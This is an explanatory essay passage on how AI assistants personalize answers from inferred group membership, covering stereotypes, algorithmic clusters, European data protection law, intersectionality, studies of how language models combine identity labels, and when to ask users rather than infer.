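A blend of stereotypes can also remain a stereotype even when the user provides plenty of evidence. Suppose the assistant has two prototypes for older users, one who wants 20% of the technical detail and another who wants 40%. Every blend of the two falls between those figures, so Ruth, who wants 90%, can never get more than 40%, however many detailed answers she chooses. A free user embedding avoids this limit if its weights can take any value and its directions include technical detail. It could still reveal a good deal about her age, which she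 would find harder to notice than a label.

Groups that an algorithm finds are a different case, because they often have no social history. Blum describes a man named Jim who meets a few dishonest Finnish-Americans and decides that Finnish-Americans are dishonest. The wider culture has no such stereotype, but Jim still fails to see the people he meets as individuals. An assistant that relies on a cluster's profile can fail its users in the same way. The profile may be less insulting than a racial stereotype, since Eidelson notes that some acts are disrespectful only because of the meaning society attaches to them, and society attaches none to "cluster 7". However, Jim misjudges only the people he meets, while a widely used assistant can apply the same profile to everyone in the cluster. Members of the cluster also may not know that it exists, in which case they can't object together as Finnish-Americans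 can.

Discrimination law mostly protects groups defined by traits such as sex or ethnicity, and many groups made by algorithms don't correspond to any of them. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), the legal scholar Sandra Wachter argues that these groups deserve protection too. People who can't tell why a system has grouped them can't do anything to leave the group, so membership affects them much as a trait they were born with would.

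### European law on inferred traits

European data protection law restricts some of these inferences. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing personal data that reveal someone's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used for identification, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. In August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a Lithuanian case that the article extends to data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly, such as a partner's name that indicates someone's sexual orientation. An assistant that infers a user's religion from questions about fasting may therefore need an exception under Article 9, even if the user never mentioned a religion.

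Age, sex and cluster membership are not on the list, but cluster membership is covered if it reveals a listed trait. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a further exception for AI development and use, which would let developers keep leftover sensitive data if removing it would take disproportionate effort.

The EU's AI Act is narrower. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned companies from using biometric data, such as a face or voice, to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban could cover an assistant that inferred a speaker's ethnicity from their voice, but not one that inferred it from the wording of a typed message, though Article 9 could still apply. The ban doesn't mention age or gender, so it wouldn't cover the voice-based inferences about elderly speakers described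 earlier.

### Reasons to take groups into account

An assistant that ignores groups is not neutral, because a single reward model fitted to everyone's choices mostly serves the majority, as the earlier example of groups P and Q showed.

Eidelson adds that ignoring someone's group can lead to misreading their individual record. If racial bias has distorted a university's admissions indicators, the university has to consider race to judge what an applicant has really achieved. A similar problem can arise with ratings of AI answers. If four out of five is high praise in one community and ordinary politeness in another, a system without information about which community a user comes from will misread their first few ratings.

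People may also want others to recognize the groups they belong to. Blum gives the example of Robert, a Black man of Caribbean origin, whose colleague talks as if all Black people shared one culture. Robert may reasonably feel that she hasn't acknowledged him. But recognition can go too far. In another of Blum's examples, Mary has no stereotype of Japanese people, but she constantly mentions that her acquaintance Noriko is Japanese. Noriko feels that Mary doesn't see her as an individual. An assistant that stores a user's nationality and brings it up in every conversation would make the same mistake.

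Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, argue that we can fail to treat someone as a member of a group, just as we can fail to treat them as an individual. Some groups have their own aims and act on them, and people sometimes act as members of these groups. If Ruth asks for help with a letter she is writing as secretary of her parish council, the letter should follow the council's decision, even if she voted against it. People over 65 are not that kind of group, because they don't make decisions together. The argument is therefore a good reason to apply a community's norms when the user is acting for that community, but no reason to apply the average preferences of the user's age group.

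### Personalization in a competitive market

Personalization also has an economic argument in its favor. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which AI companies try to steer users towards actions that suit the companies. Each company first commits to a rule for how its assistant will converse. Users then pick the most helpful assistant, talk to it and decide what to do. In the personalized version, a company can use a different rule for each user, while in the anonymous version it must use the same rule for everyone.

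The central result requires that a company's goals break down into a separate part for each user, and that each user's interests be a positively weighted sum of what the different companies want that user to do. No single company has to share the user's interests. Under these conditions, every user in the personalized version does as well in every equilibrium as they would with a perfectly aligned assistant that had only the information all the companies share. An equilibrium is a situation in which no company can gain by changing its own rules while the others keep theirs. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the guarantee. In the anonymous version, the same conditions allow an equilibrium in which users learn nothing useful.

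A numerical version of their example shows why. Two companies know which of ten treatments works, but their two users don't. A user gets 1 for choosing the right treatment, 0.2 for choosing none and 0 for choosing a wrong one. Guessing earns 0.1 on average, so an uninformed user chooses none. Company 1 gets 0.25 if user 1 chooses the right treatment and 0.75 if user 2 chooses none. Company 2 has the same payoffs with the users swapped.

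| What the assistants reveal | Each user gets | Each company gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| The answer to both users | 1 | 0.25 |
| Company 1 informs user 1, and company 2 informs user 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

If both assistants start silent and each company must use one rule for everybody, neither company will speak up, because its payoff would fall from 0.75 to 0.25. With personalization, company 1 could inform only user 1 and raise its payoff to 1. Company 2 has the same incentive with user 2, so both users end up informed, and the companies earn less than if they had both stayed silent.

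The two users in this example benefit because a company can inform one of them without informing the other. They want exactly the same thing, so the benefit doesn't come from an assistant learning how their values differ. Silence isn't inevitable in the anonymous version. If both assistants already reveal the answer, neither company can gain by going silent, because users would switch to the other assistant.

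The model also makes the strong assumption that users know how useful each assistant will be to them, choose the best one and respond perfectly to what they learn. In practice, users may find it hard to leave an assistant that has stored years of their history. The result also depends on competition. Collina and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single provider that can tailor information to each person exploits them one by one.

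They tested the model's conditions on opinion surveys, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the companies. Combinations of the language models' goals matched the groups' interests fairly well, and the match improved as they added more models, though some groups were harder to match. This supports one of the model's assumptions, but it doesn't show that competition helps these groups. Representing each group by a single set of interests also leaves out disagreement within the group.

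In *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models* (2024), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues write that personalization could make assistants useful to more people and reduce the influence of a few developers' norms. It could also lead to large-scale profiling, reinforce users' biases and make vulnerable people easier to exploit. In an earlier version of the paper, they proposed that governments set outer limits, that companies add their own restrictions, and that users make their own choices within both. Under this arrangement, Ruth could tell the assistant to disregard her age, even if using it would improve the average answer for people in their seventies.

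## What should an assistant do when a user belongs to several groups?

Anna is a nurse, a religious believer and the daughter of a man on a ventilator. His doctors have asked the family whether to continue treatment, and she asks an assistant how to think about it. Suppose the assistant has a profile for each of her groups. Its typical nurse wants survival figures in frank language and favors comfort care when recovery is unlikely. Its typical believer wants religious guidance and favors continuing treatment. Its typical adult child wants sympathy and help in talking to relatives. (These profiles are imaginary, and real nurses and believers disagree among themselves about all of this.)

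### Do labels add up?

The simplest way to combine labels is to add their effects. If nurses want 20 points more clinical detail than average and believers want 5 points less, a nurse who is a believer should want 15 points more. This works only if the two labels don't interact, meaning that faith changes what nurses want by as much as it changes what other people want.

Anna's brothers may leave the decision to her because she is the nurse in the family. She would then have a responsibility that nurses don't have for their patients and that other adult children usually share with their siblings. Neither the nurse profile nor the adult-child profile includes this responsibility, so adding the two profiles can't produce it.

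*Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) introduced the idea of intersectionality to describe such cases in law. Five Black women sued General Motors over layoffs based on seniority. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women, all of them white, before 1964. It sent the race claim to another case and refused to let the women combine the two claims. Crenshaw argues that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". But she also says that Black women sometimes face the same discrimination as white women or Black men, and sometimes the combined effects of both, so adding the effects of racism and sexism is sometimes accurate.

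A combination of groups can stand out more than either group alone, even without an interaction between them. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. Adding the two effects puts a Muslim woman √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference person, further than either label does alone. There is an interaction only if the model's ratings place her somewhere other than where addition predicts.

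In one study, 13 open models filled in questionnaires about 10,000 invented Indian personas, and researchers tested 738 pairs of identities. For about 3% of the pairs, the combined effect differed from the sum of the two identities' separate effects. The usual test, which checks only whether a combination stands out more than either identity alone, flagged 7% of the pairs, mostly different ones. Gender identity combined with sexual orientation produced the largest differences from the sum in every model, but even these were small. A typical model gave queer transgender personas anxiety scores 0.28 points lower than the two labels predicted, on a scale from 0 to 21.

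Those results describe what models attribute to people. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) examines real opinions, using 15 American surveys from 2017 to 2021. It measures how far each label shifts a group's answers from the national average, then assigns each shift a weight for how much of it appears among people with both labels. If the shifts added perfectly, both weights would be 1. The median was 0.95 for each.

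This doesn't refute Crenshaw, who was describing how institutions treat people, not how people answer multiple-choice questions. Adding up the effects of each label can also give the correct average for a group even when many of its members are far from that average. Addition is therefore a reasonable first guess for an assistant that knows only a user's labels, but it would miss what is unusual about Anna's position.

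Whether two labels interact also depends on the scale used to measure their effects. If 50% of people with neither label want a frank prognosis, and 80% of people with only one of the labels do, adding percentage points predicts an impossible 110% for people with both. Adding on the log-odds scale predicts 94%.

### Why a group for every combination fails

A developer could capture interactions by giving every combination of labels its own group. Six attributes with four values each make 4⁶ = 4,096 groups. A study with 1,500 participants can fill at most 1,500 of them, which leaves at least 63% empty. If each participant were equally likely to fall into any group, about 69% of the groups would be empty and 25% would contain one person. Real attributes are correlated, which leaves even more groups empty.

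| Attributes combined | Number of cells | Average participants in each cell |
|---|---|---|
| One | 24 | 375 |
| Two | 240 | 94 |
| Three | 1,280 | 23 |
| All six | 4,096 | 0.4 |

The same shortage can defeat a legal claim. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, another case that Crenshaw discusses, the court would not let a Black woman represent all women at the company. She therefore had to prove discrimination with statistics on Black women alone. The company had so few Black women that promoting two of them would have brought their share of supervisors up to the expected level, and the court declined to infer discrimination from such a small gap.

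Adding effects avoids the shortage because it needs only 19 numbers in this example, a baseline and three for each attribute. Including an interaction for every pair of values takes another 135. Partial pooling makes these interactions usable by shrinking each cell's estimate toward the additive prediction, and it shrinks the estimate more when the cell has fewer people. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 among people within a cell and 2 among true interactions. If a cell's average is 12 points from the additive prediction, the model's estimate is 1.7 points from it when the cell has four people and 9.6 when it has a hundred.

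The risk is that real interactions in small cells go unnoticed. Rahul and colleagues' main test found little sign of interactions involving caste, because those cells were small. When they changed only caste and class in each persona, an interaction appeared in 12 of the 13 models. Researchers can't run this second test on Anna because it requires an invented persona they can edit.

Prototype weights don't require cells, since the system can estimate Anna's share of each prototype from her own choices. But her blend can contain only what the prototypes contain, and perhaps none of them includes being the family's designated decision-maker. If she writes "my brothers want me to decide because I'm the nurse", the assistant learns about the interaction from that sentence, without needing data on other people like her.

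### How language models handle combinations

Language models often fail to use all the labels they receive. Rennard and Xypolopoulos asked eight models to predict the survey answers of people with one, two or three labels. In 75% to 82% of cases with two labels, a model's errors were closer to its errors for one of the labels alone than to the sum of its errors for each. Chance accounts for part of this. For GPT-4o-mini, the figure was 78%, and the researchers calculated that it would be 40% if the model added the labels perfectly and 84% if it used only one.

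Newer models did no better, with 79% for GPT-5.5 and 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. Telling models to integrate both identities didn't help either of the two tested. Models given three labels behaved as if they had at most two in at least 90% of cases. They dropped race and religion too often, although these had the strongest links to people's opinions.

A model that did this to Anna might overlook her faith. But the experiment asked models to imitate survey respondents, not advise them, and it didn't include occupation or family role. Learning to add the shifts for each label would also do little for the models' accuracy by itself, because their predictions for single labels were already poor. When the researchers added the true shifts, about 6% of respondents would have had to change their answers to match the prediction, compared with 24% for GPT-4o-mini's own predictions.

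Adding more attributes can make predictions worse. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that, across five tasks, models agreed most with people when given a few informative attributes and less when given the full set. On one task, a Mistral model's agreement score rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when it was given LGBTQ status and political affiliation. The most useful attributes differed between models and tasks, so no single short list would suit every assistant.

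Models also fill in what a description leaves out. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025) reports that models playing assigned personas often relied on stereotypes for unstated traits, or on a default persona when no stereotype applied. If Anna mentioned only her job, an assistant might therefore attribute to her views on religion that she had never expressed.

Unusual combinations of traits pose a further problem. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) calls a persona incongruous if one of its traits makes another less likely, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending. Such people are common in survey data, where 44.5% of American liberals and conservatives held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side. The researchers asked seven models to write statements from a persona's point of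 view and counted how many of the statements supported the stance in the prompt.

| Subject | Typical combinations | Incongruous combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The average gap was 9.7 points. The prompt stated the persona's view, so when a model wrote the opposite, the label had overridden direct evidence. The figures come from models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so they are mainly of historical interest.

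Rennard and Xypolopoulos found no extra error for rare combinations. Republican atheists seemed especially hard to predict, with an error of 0.277, but 0.099 of that came from having so few real ones to compare with. The remaining 0.178 was below the average for typical profiles. They suspect the same sampling noise affected earlier studies, but it can't explain the gap Liu and colleagues reported in 2024, because that study compared each statement with the prompt, not with a small sample of people. The two studies also tested different abilities, and a model can predict rare and common groups equally badly and still drift towards a stereotype when it writes at length.

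In the test by Sun and colleagues, the counter-stereotypical personas that drew fewer stereotyped claims were designed to be conspicuous. A language model wrote some of them under instructions to defy expectations about the persona's occupation. Anna's combination is much less conspicuous, so an assistant may not notice that it needs to set the stereotypes aside.

### Four answers to Anna

Hard assignment gives Anna one group's answer. If she is classed as a nurse, she gets survival rates and a case for comfort care. If she is classed as a believer, she gets religious reasons to continue. If she is classed as a daughter, she gets sympathy and advice on talking to her brothers. Each answer might help, but each leaves out something she may need for her decision.

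A blend can combine all three profiles in its tone and content. It can state the prognosis plainly, express sympathy and suggest talking to a hospital chaplain, because none of these excludes the others. Blending becomes a problem when the profiles lead to incompatible actions. Suppose treatment runs from 0 (comfort care only) to 10 (everything available), with the nurse profile's ideal point at 0 and the believer profile's at 10. If each profile's score is minus the squared distance from its ideal point, the equally weighted average is −50 at either extreme and −25 at the midpoint. The system then recommends the midpoint, which might mean keeping the ventilator but not treating new infections.

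Neither profile contains that view. Someone who fits the nurse profile might object that it prolongs dying, and someone who fits the believer profile that it withholds care. Some families choose a middle course for their own reasons, but the system reached it by averaging. If each profile instead scored its own choice 10, the opposite choice 0 and the midpoint 2, the blended scores would be 5, 5 and 2, and the midpoint would lose. The recommendation therefore depends on how the model scores compromises. PAL, for instance, uses squared distances, which favor the middle.

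With a setting-dependent blend, the assistant would try to identify which part of Anna's life a question concerns. This works for some follow-up questions. If she asks how likely her father is to breathe unaided, the assistant can use clinical terms, and if she asks how her church views stopping treatment, it can turn to religious teaching. Her first question is harder to place because it is a medical question about her father, and the answer may depend on her faith.

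*Group Preference Alignment* (Mondal, Stokes and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that tailors answers to a group only in contexts where the group's preferences differ. It searches real conversation logs for the largest differences between groups and turns them into readable rubrics. The system can then add the relevant rubric to a prompt or use the rubrics to train models for particular groups. The method improved alignment with group preferences in both automatic and human evaluations. With a rubric for nurses, the assistant might skip definitions of medical terms without assuming anything about what Anna believes. But the rubric would still describe nurses in general, so she would need a way to override it.

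An assistant can ask Anna for information that none of the profiles contain. "Do you know what your father would have wanted?" is a better question than "Are you asking as a nurse or as a daughter?", since she is both. In medical ethics, relatives who decide for a patient are generally expected to follow the patient's own wishes if they know them. Her father's values may therefore matter more than any of hers, and an assistant that only refines its model of Anna won't ask about them.

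### When to ask and when to infer

Asking takes the user's time, so an assistant shouldn't do it before every answer. Let p be the chance that its leading guess is right, L the cost of a wrong guess and q the cost of a question. If the user's reply settles the matter, the assistant should ask when

q < (1 − p) · L.

In the earlier example of groups P and Q, the leading guess was right with probability 0.62. If a wrong guess causes a loss of 1, acting on the guess has an expected loss of 0.38, so the assistant should ask whenever the loss from asking is less than 0.38.

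The probability has to match how often the system's guesses are right. A system that exaggerates the differences between groups might assign a probability of 0.90 to guesses that are right only 62% of the time. It would then ask the user only if the penalty for asking were below 0.10, and would rely on stereotypes in many cases where it should have asked.

The user's reply can also help the assistant with later questions. If the user belongs to one hidden group, learning their first choice raises the chance of guessing the next one correctly from 0.62 to 0.76. If one similar question will follow and the user wouldn't otherwise correct a wrong guess, asking is worthwhile as long as the inconvenience is at most 0.38 + 0.14 = 0.52. For a user with known mixed membership, the limit stays at 0.38.

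The assistant can also offer several views. Suppose the leading guess is right 62% of the time, the second guess 28%, and neither 10%. Reading a second view reduces the user's benefit by 0.15. A question reduces it by 0.30, and misunderstandings lead to a wrong answer 2% of the time.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Act on the leading guess | Offer two views | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | **0.08** | 0.17 | 0.30 |
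| 1 | 0.38 | **0.25** | 0.32 |
| 20 | 7.60 | 2.15 | **0.70** |

The lowest expected loss in each row is in bold. The assistant should guess when a mistake would be trivial, such as using bullet points for someone who dislikes them. It should offer two views when a mistake would matter moderately, and ask when a mistake could be serious. The exact boundaries depend on the invented numbers, but higher stakes always make asking more attractive as long as the user's replies are more reliable than the assistant's guesses.

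Anna's question belongs in the last row, since the family can't reverse a decision to stop treatment once her father has died. The assistant can still give useful facts while it waits for her reply. If she doesn't know what he would have wanted, or hasn't settled her own view, another question about her preferences may not help. The assistant could set out the cases for continuing and for stopping, and explain what each assumes about his chances and his wishes. It should present these as views that people hold, without telling her which one a believer or a nurse ought to choose.

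### What users accept and want to control

An assistant could also learn about Anna from her past conversations. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react to such inferences, using a tool that drew conclusions from the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users. The users rated 215 of these conclusions, with an average comfort of 4.0 out of 5, and reported more curiosity than distress. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. One participant was upset by a conclusion about her perseverance under strain, which the tool drew from conversations about caregiving and coursework.

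Participants rated 166 inferences as accurate but considered 23 of these not useful for the system to know. Some objected because the information came from another part of their lives, such as family matters appearing in an account they used mostly for work. Anna might likewise accept an assistant that remembers her job but not one that raises her father's illness while she is planning a shift.

Comfort also depended on who would use the inference and what it was about.

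| Type of inference | Used by the AI platform | Used by advertisers | Used by tools that act for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| Interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
| Relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |

Participants wanted to correct wrong inferences, restrict the use of some correct ones, and have others expire when a task was over. They also objected when the system drew a lasting conclusion from a single remark. The sample was small, young and familiar with AI, and the inferences came from a research tool rather than ChatGPT's record of its users. The ratings are therefore better evidence of the kinds of control people want than of how many people want them.

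### Developers' rules and memory settings

Some of these ideas appear in the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's published rules for its models. It instructs the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Context, background knowledge or the user's history can override guidelines, the lowest level of instructions. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, personalization must not override higher-level principles. An assistant could therefore adapt its style to Anna's history, but the general instruction on clarifying questions doesn't specify how confident the assistant must be before acting on a guess about her faith.

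OpenAI updated the Model Spec on August 18, 2026. The summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) covers relationships with teenage users, false or unsupported premises, and clarity about what the model can do, but lists no new rule about inferring identity. The rule on unsupported premises could help if Anna's question contained a mistaken assumption, but it concerns the user's premises, not the assistant's. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI describes the Model Spec as partly a target and says that its models don't yet follow it perfectly.

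Anthropic relies more on judgment. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic explains that it usually wants its model, Claude, to understand a situation well enough to work out for itself any rules it might have been given. This could suit Anna, because no list of rules will cover every combination of job, faith and family. But it makes the assistant's behavior harder to check in advance than a numerical threshold for asking would.

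Users have some control through memory settings, since major AI platforms let people read and delete stored memories, as Monteiro and colleagues note. But a memory records what the user said, such as "my father is on a ventilator", while an inference such as "Anna prefers clinical language about death" goes beyond what she said. The researchers propose showing users each inference with the messages behind it, so that they can reject it, correct it, limit its use or let it expire. Anna may have wanted clinical language only for one conversation about one decision, but an assistant that kept the inference could use the same tone months later when she asks for help with her father's eulogy.
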